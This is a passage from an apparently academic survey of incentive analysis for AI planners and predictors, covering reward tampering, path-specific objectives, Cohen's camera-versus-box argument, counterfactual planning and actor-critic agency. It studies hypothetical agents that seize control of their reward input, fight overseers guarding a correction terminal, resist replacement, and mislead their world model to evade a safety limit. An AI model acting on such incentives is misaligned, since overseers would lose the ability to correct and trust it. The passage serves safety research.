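Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to read the predictor's estimates correctly. A predictor might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. As with the reward function, a planner that foresees this may have an incentive to preserve the present predictor, while a planner that ignores it has no such incentive.

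The estimate must also include whatever the task is about. Training a predictor to forecast observations does not reward it for keeping track of a diamond that no later observation could reveal.

Hibbard's remedy also requires a predictor trained only for accuracy. A predictor trained on the planner's return, like some in the previous section, could raise that return by estimating that there are diamonds everywhere.

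Hibbard describes his case against self-delusion in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* as a demonstration by examples. Everitt and colleagues state general conditions under which the incentive disappears. They also prove that a reward function with access to the planner's whole history of actions and observations could remove the incentive, as long as some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The function could reward the planner only for following that policy, which in the grid means taking one step up and one to the right, and then stopping. But anyone who could write such a function could program the route directly.

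### Removing chosen paths from the objective

Several of these designs apply the same idea to different variables. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn it into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Examples are a person's political beliefs and the computer that runs the reward function.

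Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. The planner then scores each action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the return that the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default. The action still affects everything else. Calculating the return this way removes every arrow in the graph that runs into the delicate part from the planner's actions or from the rest of the world that they affect. No path from the actions to the return then passes through the delicate part, so there is no control incentive on it.

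The designer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or by freezing the delicate part at its present value. The counterfactual reward function uses a default policy. Scoring plans with today's reward function freezes the reward function, and scoring a recommender by the reader's original opinion freezes the opinion.

The score is hard to calculate over more than one step because the rest of the world has to respond to one action while the delicate part responds to another. Designers cannot, in general, arrange this in an experiment, so they have to compute the score in a simulation or make further assumptions, which again makes the score depend on the predictor.

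Farquhar and colleagues tested the method first in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can barge that person into the river. The person's position is the delicate part. The last column shows the average reward if the designers had thought to subtract 11 for barging:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With a penalty for barging |
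|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by barging and will not push the person into the river on purpose. If a random action does push the person in, the agent then takes the short path, because it responds to the actual state of the world.

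The second test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which selection among recommenders sped up changes in readers' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated those interests as delicate but allowed recommenders to influence readers' loyalty to the service. The researchers chose which recommenders to copy by how well each would have done if interests had developed by default.

Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in readers' interests, and simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it.

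Interests still drifted under every method, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated readers always grow fonder of whatever they see. More accurate recommendations sped up the drift by showing readers the same topics more often. Removing the incentive did not rule out accidental influence, as with the recommender scored on its reader's original opinion.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They say stability seems hard to prove, although a single example can disprove it.

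On tampering, the method looks better suited to reward functions than to readers as evaluators. A planner doing ordinary work is unlikely to rewrite a well-isolated reward function by accident, and very unlikely to do so in a way that increases the reward. But readers' opinions change in response to what they read, whether or not anyone is trying to change them.

### Does the reward come from the box or the camera?

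Most of these designs assume the planner has the right function to maximise, or at least knows what its feedback is evidence of. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it observes cannot distinguish the reward from what the reward is meant to indicate.

In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two world models equally well. In one, the reward is the number on the box, and in the other it is the number the camera sees.

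The agent can find out whether the box model or the camera model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box model. No observation could refute the camera model in the same way. The agent will then try to make the camera see a 1 forever, and will have reason to secure the camera against every threat, including people who might interfere.

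Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent thinks the camera model is beforehand. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, so that controlling what the camera sees would gain the agent 0.4 per step if the camera model is right, and running the test loses it 0.1. If the two models are equally likely, the agent can expect to gain about 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 over 1,000 steps. If the camera model has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the test isn't worthwhile, because the expected gain is only 0.0004.

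In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the conclusion and explains where most of them might fail:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests what is worth testing | Agents designed not to; Cohen has designed one |
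| It does not find the camera model far less plausible than the box model | Chess, where "I am rewarded for winning" is much the simpler model |
| Testing is cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, and concerned only with rewards before the door opens |
| It can beat weaker opponents who try to stop it | Cohen considers this one clear |

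Cohen argues that designers could not show the agent that what the camera sees is not what matters just by covering the lens now and then and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. The camera model would need only a small amendment to fit this evidence, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thinks that making the camera model ever more complicated in this way might be worth researching.

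Cohen also proposes a pessimistic planner, which scores each plan by the lowest reward that any of its plausible world models predicts. At least one of these models is likely to predict a low reward for any drastic new action, so the planner chooses familiar actions instead.

The ambiguity matters less if designers write the reward function themselves and apply it to the predictor's estimates, because the planner then has nothing to infer from its rewards. It returns when the reward function is learned, because a reward model trained on human ratings may have learned to predict either good work or high ratings. The two differ only when someone has fooled the rater. Direct learning avoids the problem only because the designer specifies how feedback relates to what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues had already found that this relationship cannot be learned from data.

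Alex Turner rejects the premise that trained agents pursue reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training will strengthen the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and bin it. When the robot later understands what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because its past decisions were about rubbish. Turner adds that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

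In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to discover what counts as success as it goes along. An agent that must do well in a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison, because it can test people only in situations that really occur, while a training algorithm with a world model can also test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where the policy would gain by tampering.

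In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a world model. A planner that compares forecasts is a different case. If it is programmed to choose the action with the highest forecast reward, it pursues reward by construction, and with a good enough predictor it can discover that tampering would increase its reward without having tried it. Turner's argument is stronger against the idea that a planner will *learn* to care about the camera when its designers gave it some other function to maximise.

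In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope remarks that even an agent that cared only about rubbish would probably want control of the button, to stop anyone changing its values in ways it would not endorse. The same incentive leads a planner with a fixed function to block its engineers when it foresees a replacement.

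## Does the planner gain by shaping the predictor's training data?

A planner's actions also decide what the predictor learns, as they do in the cooling plant, where the networks retrain every day. Over two rounds, the loop looks like this:

```
first action ----> log ----> world model ----> second action ----> second reward
      |                           |                                      ^
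      v                           |                                      |
first reward                      +---------- (in some systems) ---------+
```

The lower arrow is present only if the model also helps compute the reward, as it does when a planner's reward depends on the estimated state of the world.

A planner that counts only the first reward has no control incentive on the log or the model, because neither lies on a path to that reward. If it also counts the second reward, both lie on a path from its first action to its utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on each. This analysis treats the second action as an ordinary variable that responds to the model in a fixed way.

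### Exploring and misleading

Suppose a familiar setting saves 5 units of energy a day and a new one saves either 8 or 0, with equal probability. Using the familiar setting for two days saves 10. Using the new one on the first day saves 4 on average. Retraining the model on the result then lets the planner choose the better setting on the second day, which saves either 8 or 5, an average of 6.5. The expected total is 10.5, so a planner that looks two days ahead will try the new setting first.

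Suppose that another setting saves 8 but overheats the clinic on hot afternoons, and that the planner must discard any setting that the model predicts will overheat it. If the planner first uses this setting in the afternoon, the log records the overheating and the next model predicts it, so the planner must discard the setting. The planner saves 8 and then 5, for a total of 13. If it first uses the setting at night, it saves only 6, but the next model predicts that the setting is safe. The planner can then save 8 the following afternoon, for a total of 14. A planner trained on many such pairs of days could learn this pattern without any account of why it works.

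Both plans follow the same path in the graph, from the action through the log, the model and the second action to the reward. Distinguishing them requires the equations, which show that a more accurate model would help the first planner but reduce the second one's energy savings. If a model only helps an agent to pursue the same reward on both days, an agent that reasons correctly can't expect to lose reward by learning more. Misleading the model helps the planner when the model is also used for something else, such as enforcing a limit or computing the score. An analyst who finds this path should therefore check what else the model is used for.

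Forbidding all influence on the data would make training less efficient. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) shows that expert demonstrations are often so uniform that a model can predict the next state without using the action, much as the cooling networks learned to ignore the settings. In a simulated manipulation task, adding 500 actively collected episodes to 3,000 demonstrations gave as much control over the robot's gripper as training on 300,000 expert episodes. *OnlineWM* (2026) replaces fixed recordings with data the system actively collects during training, so loops of this kind may well become more common.

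Some rewards for exploration produce useless data. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a display that shows one of eight equally likely symbols produces 3 bits each time. A planner rewarded for surprise could watch it forever. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that rewards based on surprise keep paying for known randomness of this kind, although the agent learns nothing about the world. *Learning progress* avoids the problem by rewarding the difference

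log p(observation | updated model) − log p(observation | old model)

The amount an observation improves the model is zero for pure noise, because seeing another random symbol doesn't help the model predict better. But measuring this improvement requires testing the updated model on something it has already seen. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that, in general, the prediction errors of a model that learns from its context can't supply this measurement.

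### Breaking the loop

Designers can remove the path through the data in several ways:

| Arrangement | Path from the planner's action through the data to a later reward? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner counts only rewards that come before the next retraining | No | It never gives up reward to explore |
| The model is frozen | No | Its errors remain |
| Another policy collects the data in a separate copy of the environment | No | The data may miss situations that the planner reaches |
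| Another policy collects the data in the same environment | Possibly, because the planner can change what that policy encounters | Less control over what the model learns |

The first arrangement applies *MONA*'s reasoning about later states to later models. In the example, a one-day planner uses the familiar setting because 5 is more than 4. It would also use the dangerous setting in the afternoon, when the log would expose the problem. The protection weakens if developers select planners by their performance over many rounds, just as selecting predictors by their accuracy after release can reward influence.

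### Exploiting a model that cannot change

Freezing the model prevents the planner from shaping it, but the planner can still exploit its errors. If a model of a maze wrongly allows movement through a wall, the plan with the highest predicted reward may go through that wall. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It can happen without a causal arrow from the planner's actions to the model, because the errors already exist and the planner finds them when it searches for high predicted reward.

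Freezing the predictor can therefore show whether a planner was shaping the training data or exploiting the predictor's errors. Once retraining stops, the planner gains nothing by shaping the data, but it can still exploit errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the planner can vary its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all policies are equally good, either in the model or in reality. The result holds even among near-optimal policies. It doesn't mean the planner will choose a badly misjudged policy, since the wrongly ranked pair may differ very little in value.

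The paper therefore also asks when a model and reality can disagree by more than some amount ε in both directions. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured as total variation distance. Such a disagreement is impossible if the effective planning horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires reducing the error to 0.01%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step helped.

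Designers usually respond to exploitation by penalising uncertainty, as the cooling planner does when its networks disagree, or by collecting more data where the model is wrong. If the planner collects that data, it again influences what the model is trained on. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead repairs the model with judgements about imagined sequences. The method generates pairs of sequences with random actions, starting mostly from states where the model is uncertain, and a judge picks the more physically realistic sequence in each pair. The judge must not pick a sequence for being more successful, because an imagined sequence can reach the end of a maze by passing through walls.

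In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgements raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the starting states uniformly gave 93.2%. A program that knew the true rules stood in for the human judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. The design is attractive here because the planner's actions don't supply the training examples.

### When predictability earns a reward

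The lower arrow in the diagram matters most when the planner's reward depends on how well the model predicts. Suppose one room produces one of eight equally likely outcomes at each step and another is silent. The first room gives 3 bits of surprise per step and the second gives none, so an agent that minimises surprise avoids 30 bits over ten steps by staying in the silent room.

Whether moving is worthwhile also depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent starts in the noisy room, and moving takes one step and incurs a loss of 10 bits. Over ten steps, moving is better because the total loss is 10 bits, compared with 30 for staying. Over three steps, staying is better because it loses only 9 bits.

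In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a reward of this kind. Their method, surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, keeps a model of the states the agent has visited in the current episode. The agent's reward is the log-probability the model gave to its new state, and the model then updates on that state. The policy receives the model's parameters as input, so it can learn how its actions will change them.

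An agent can gain by shaping such a model. Suppose there are two states, and the model estimates the probability of each as its number of visits plus one, divided by the total number of visits plus two. An agent that stays in one state for ten steps incurs a total surprise of log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while an agent that alternates between them incurs about 11.4 bits. Both states were equally predictable at the start, and the first agent made one more predictable by repeating it.

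In Tetris, where falling pieces create disorder unless the player clears them, agents rewarded only for minimising surprise learned to play almost perfectly. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks and played worse. In other tests, surprise-minimising agents dodged fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid with the same reward learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, whereas humanoids rewarded for novelty jumped off.

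One test resembled the choice between the two rooms. Enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end, and the doors moved between episodes. An agent trained only to minimise surprise didn't explore enough to find the room. When it also received a bonus for exploring, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later.

These experiments show that agents will reorganise their surroundings to make them predictable when rewarded for it. The behaviour looked skilful because Berseth and colleagues chose environments where order requires skill. They acknowledge that in a static world the agent may find a trivial solution, and they expected poor results on most Atari games. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that neither seeking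 nor avoiding surprise works everywhere. They built an agent that switches between the two according to how much it can control the disorder.

The surprise can also come from people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds the reward to a system that influences people's energy use through prices, where minimising the agent's surprise means minimising day-to-day changes in that use. The paper presents this stability as a benefit to users, but the same reward would penalise a change of habit that they wanted to make.

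### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar incentive in people. Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain's basic aim is to minimise prediction error, and active inference is the version that extends this to action. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone asked why such a brain wouldn't seek out a dark, empty room and stay there. Hunger alone doesn't answer the question, because someone lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that she will get hungrier.

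One reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that agents have prior beliefs, some of them innate, under which being shut in a dark room is surprising. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, add that these beliefs are optimistic. For example, a person predicts that she will be well fed, and eats to make the prediction come true.

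In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different reply, which depends on the horizon. An agent that minimises expected free energy, a measure related to prediction error over a sequence of future actions, is rewarded for information it expects to gain. It therefore leaves the room to learn about the world, even if this increases its errors for a while.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone argue that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so the first reply implicitly reintroduces desires. They also object that people often try to prevent what they predict, as when someone who expects to drink too much takes less cash to the bar. They criticize the second reply because nobody has specified the time horizon, which could be a day or a lifetime.

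The first objection is less serious for someone designing a planner, since a designer can add preferences to the objective. But keeping the agent out of the dark room then depends on the designer getting those preferences right. The credit for information is a weaker safeguard, because it disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent that knows the eight outcomes are equally likely learns nothing by watching more of them, and the silent room still saves 3 bits per step.

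### Planning in one world and acting in another

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman proposes removing the incentive to shape training data from the calculation that chooses the action, while still letting real actions affect the data. He represents the agent with two diagrams, a *learning world* and a *planning world*. The learning world contains the real environment, the agent's actions and a growing record of observations, from which a learning system builds a predictive model, L. The planning world starts from the current state and uses L to predict the results of each action. The agent computes the best policy in the planning world and takes the resulting action in the learning world.

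In Holtman's basic design, the planning world has no record of observations, so the path through the data exists only in the learning world, and the planner calculates as though L will never change. Such a planner would expect to save 8 on both afternoons with the dangerous setting, so it would have no reason to hide the problem by running it at night. It also wouldn't try the uncertain setting just to learn about it. Holtman's designs can add exploration by sometimes taking a random action.

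An analyst who drew only the diagram of the learning world would find the path and report a possible incentive. Holtman notes that an agent's indifference usually isn't visible in that diagram, so he drew the second one.

A designer can also make the planning world deliberately wrong. In Holtman's main example, people use an input terminal to send the agent improved reward functions. The current function counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the first step to enter a function that pays 10^10,000 whatever happens. Over two steps, with paperclip production in the second, the forecasts are:

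| First action | Accurate planning world | Counterfactual planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Enter the new function | 0 + 10^10,000 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

In the accurate planning world, even a 1% chance of taking control of the terminal would justify the agent fighting the people who guard it. The counterfactual planning world reroutes the causal arrows so that the function now in the terminal scores every future step. The agent then behaves like the earlier planner, which uses today's function and ignores future changes. It still makes paperclips, but the terminal keeps working in the learning world, so the agent's next plan uses any correction people send.

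The agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, so it may still have an incentive to use the terminal itself as scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. In the planning world, the terminal doesn't work, so an accurate model may predict that people there will attack the agent when they can't correct it. The real agent may then prepare for an attack that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to make.

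All this assumes what Holtman calls *reasonable learning*, meaning that after some time L approximates the real environment well enough for the application. The approximation must hold for every combination of state and action, including those the agent has never tried. A table that stored what followed each recorded state could match the record perfectly but fail this requirement because it ignores the action. Another model might predict the agent's behaviour from a description of the agent's hardware, so the actions considered in the plan would not affect the forecast.

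Holtman relies on a preference for simpler models, a large record and random exploration to rule out such models. He accepts that these measures don't eliminate the risk. A mistaken L could make a harmful action look harmless, and a random action could itself do damage. The counterfactual design removes a reason to corrupt the data, but the planner still depends on data good enough to show what its actions do.

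## Can a system have an incentive that none of its parts has?

Testing the predictor and the planner separately can miss what they do together. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem privately in 2019 with an example from actor-critic learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the example and proposes a solution.

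The critic is a predictor that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring. Its score is the negative of its squared error on the action taken. The actor is a simple planner whose score is the critic's estimate for the action it takes, not the reward itself.

Suppose going left leads to a state worth 1 and going right leads to a state worth 3. Once both components have learned, the critic's estimates are 1 and 3, and the actor goes right.

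```
action ----> state ----> reward ----> critic's score
   |                                        ^
   |                                        |
   +----> estimate for that action ---------+
          (the actor's score)
                    ^
                    |
            critic's estimates
```

No arrow runs from the critic's estimates to the action, because this actor chooses its action without using them. It learned which way to go from the critic's estimates in earlier rounds.

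Together, the actor and critic reliably bring about the state worth 3, although neither has a control incentive on the state. The actor's action affects the state, but the state doesn't affect the actor's score. If the actor went right and the state responded as though the actor had gone left, the actor's score would still be 3, the critic's estimate for going right. The critic's score depends on the state through the reward, but its estimates can't change the state within a round.

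Christiano's version of the diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. The single-agent test then finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion is wrong, because for practical purposes the system is trying to influence both.

### Swapping the two states

Now suppose that someone swaps the states, so that going left leads to the state worth 3.

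| Situation | Critic's estimates (left, right) | Actor's choice | Reward | Critic's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | Right | 3 | 0 |
| States swapped, critic held fixed | 1, 3 | Right | 1 | 4 |
| States swapped, critic relearns | 3, 1 | Left | 3 | 0 |

The actor's score depends only on the critic's estimates, so the actor keeps going right if the critic can't relearn. If the critic can, its estimates change, the actor changes its choice, and the pair ends up in the better state again.

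Like the middle row, the single-agent test evaluates the effect of changing a variable's value while every component keeps its present way of responding. But the steering happens because the components change how they respond.

### Rules that respond to other rules

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by pairing every variable in the diagram with a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines that variable's value. The actor's choice in one round is an ordinary variable, while its learned tendency to go right and the rule for which action leads to which state are mechanism variables. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules adapt to which others.

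They illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time instead, this chance would fall to 0.3, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would choose left. The rule for the mouse's choice therefore depends on the rule for slipping.

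Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their procedure for finding agents uses experiments:

1. Hold all the variables and rules fixed except two. Change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
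2. For each arrow from one rule to another, check whether the second rule responds to the first variable for its own sake. It does if the response continues when that variable no longer affects anything else, and stops when the responding variable no longer affects anything.
3. Where both checks succeed, label the responding variable a decision and the other a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

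The mouse's choice responds to where the cheese is likely to be, and finding cheese has no further effects in this model, so it is a utility. The choice also responds to the ice, but only because the mouse's position affects whether it finds the cheese.

To change a rule in such an experiment, the experimenter has to keep the change in place for many rounds so that a learner can adapt to it. A change in a single round after learning has finished affects only the ordinary variable.

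This distinction also determines whether a trained system counts as an agent. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning system counts as an agent while it is training, but the policy it produces generally doesn't once its parameters are frozen.

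### Why the procedure finds two agents

In the actor-critic example, the critic's estimates respond when someone swaps the states. The actor's choice doesn't respond to the swap while the critic's estimates stay fixed, but it does respond to a change in those estimates:

```
which action reaches which state ----> critic's estimates ----> actor's learned choice
```

The procedure's second step finds that the critic responds to its accuracy score for the score's own sake, and that the actor responds in the same way to its own score, the estimate for its action. No arrow of this kind runs from the critic's score to the actor's choice, or from the actor's score to the critic's estimates. The procedure therefore identifies two agents with different utilities.

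Christiano's diagram wrongly treats the actor as an ordinary variable with a fixed rule. Once the actor is an agent too, the control-incentive test no longer applies, because Everitt and colleagues defined it for a single decision-maker. Running the test on each component in turn, as above, doesn't help, because each run holds the other component's rule fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the theory needs an incentive concept for several agents that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also calls this extension an important next step, because many proposals for safe AI involve several agents.

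In the meantime, an analyst can use a coarser diagram. If she leaves out the critic and both scores, only the action, the state and the reward remain:

```
action ----> state ----> reward
```

This diagram has one agent, whose utility is the reward, and by the ordinary test that agent has a control incentive on the state. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

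That makes the number of agents depend on the modeller's choice of variables. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's post summarising the paper, Ryan Carey objected that there may be no objectively right way to divide a physical system into variables and rules. He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answered that a reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He added that when a situation repeats many times, the choice of ordinary variables determines the division. zac_kenton expects that modelling a system at a different level of detail may change how many agents are found, but not whether any are found.

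This is mostly a reason for someone checking a design to draw more than one diagram. The two-agent diagram shows how the steering comes about, and the coarse one shows what the pair steers towards. An analyst who drew only the two-agent diagram and tested each part would have missed the incentive.

### A user model that carries old influence

Rules that adapt can also mislead an analyst when there is only one agent. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender is scored on the clicks that a separately trained user model predicts from the reader's original opinion. Its diagram therefore has no path from the post through the reader's changed opinion to the score. Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram doesn't show where the user model came from.

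In the earlier example, a model that correctly describes the original reader predicts 1 click for the neutral post and 0.5 for the provocative one. Suppose the developers instead fit the model to past clicks, where neutral posts received 1 click and provocative posts received 2.5 because they had inflamed their readers. A recommender that maximises this model's predictions will choose the provocative post.

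Now suppose that readers are different and provocative posts leave their opinions unchanged:

| Readers | Choice under a model of the original reader | Choice under a model fitted to past clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative posts inflame them | Neutral (1 against 0.5) | Provocative (2.5 against 1) |
| Provocative posts leave them unmoved | Neutral (1 against 0.5) | Neutral (1 against 0.5) |

With the fitted model, the recommender's choice depends on how posts influence readers, although the diagram has no path through the influenced opinion. The dependence runs through the rules, because the way readers respond to posts affects the fitted model, which affects what the recommender learns to show.

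The control-incentive test gives the right answer here, because once the model is fixed, changing the current reader's opinion doesn't change the score. But this doesn't make the recommender safe, because it still chooses posts for an effect they had on earlier readers. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, it influences readers in a goal-directed way, since its behaviour adapts to how posts influence them.

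Everitt and colleagues warned that the user model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, so they probably had the safe version in mind. Farquhar and colleagues state more precisely that the estimate of the reader's default opinion must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. Developers would violate this requirement if they kept refitting the user model to the recommender's own click records. But the safe and unsafe recommenders have the same influence diagram, so an analyst who sees only the diagram can't tell which one she has.

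### When to trust the graph

Kenton and colleagues say that this example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, including its use in the work on reward tampering and path-specific objectives. They are partly criticizing their own work, since Everitt is an author of all these papers. They propose trusting the method only when the rules for all non-decision variables do not adapt to any other rule.

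Physical laws are usually independent of the other rules in a system. Air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, even though some countries are much higher than others. Many methods in causal machine learning assume that all rules are independent in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for agents' decision rules, which adapt to the rules around them.

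In a predictor-planner system, the condition often fails for the most important parts. A reward model that learns from human ratings adapts to how raters respond to what they see. The cooling plant's networks adapt each day to the results of the planner's actions. An analyst could satisfy the condition by modeling the networks as a second agent, but then the single-agent test wouldn't apply. The test is better justified when the planner uses a frozen predictor, the program that computes the reward is fixed, and nothing else in the environment learns. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the method to rules that depend on one another.

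The discovery procedure assumes that every agent responds optimally to each change and doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason. It can also miscount agents that share a utility. When a human and a robot assistant both act to satisfy the human's preferences, the procedure labels them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake. The same problem would arise with a world model and a policy that both train on the same return.

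### When several parts count as one agent

Kenton and colleagues offered the coarse actor-critic diagram without proving that it was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the proof and a general definition of a collective agent. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces it with one agent correctly predicts what the group does, including when circumstances change.

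The simpler model is a valid *abstraction* if two ways of making a prediction always agree. An analyst can make a change in the detailed model, work out the result, and translate it into the simpler model's terms. Or she can translate the change first and work out the result in the simpler model. In symbols, with V for the detailed variables and V* for the simpler ones, the condition is

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

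where τ translates values and ω translates changes in the rules. The condition must hold for every change that has a translation, and also when nothing changes. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simpler model's rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

For the actor and critic, they use two actions and two states. Let s(a) be the probability that action a leads to the second state, and let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. The critic's correct estimate for action a is

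Q(a) = (1 − s(a)) × r₁ + s(a) × r₂

The actor takes the action with the higher estimate. The estimate Q(a) equals the expected reward from action a, so the actor chooses exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would. This holds for any change to s, r₁ or r₂. Removing the critic from the description therefore gives a strong abstraction with one agent whose utility is the reward.

The proof assumes the critic is right about both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's score alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose the critic in the original example estimates a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The actor goes left and receives a reward of 1, so the critic's error is zero. Neither component can improve its score by changing only its own behaviour, and the pair stays in the worse state.

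Occasional exploration would correct the critic by showing it what happens on the right. Such exploration also made predictors honest in decision markets. So making a predictor honest about every action also makes the combined predictor and planner better at maximising reward.

The abstraction also does not cover changes to the critic alone, because the simpler model has no variable for the critic. If someone freezes the critic and then swaps the states, as in the middle row of the first table, the pair no longer behaves like a reward maximiser.

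Sharing a goal is not enough to make a group a collective agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share the same utility. They both get 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. But two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0, because if either switched alone, they would both get nothing. If each expected the other to adapt to its choice, they would both choose 1, and it would then be correct to describe them as a single agent.

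The actor and critic are the reverse case. They have different utilities, and neither maximises reward, but together they form an agent that does.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as anything whose rule maximises the expected value of some utility, given all the other rules. By this definition everything is an agent, because any behaviour maximises a utility that is always zero. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other rules.

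They prove that a group can't form a non-trivial agent under three conditions:

- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The rules of the components that make up the supposed agent never respond to changes in any other rule.
- The simpler model keeps all the distinctions between the inputs to the agent's decision.

Because the abstraction is strong, each set of circumstances in the simpler model results from some set of changes in the detailed model. The components follow the same rules in every case, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The supposed agent must therefore do so too, which means it doesn't adapt.

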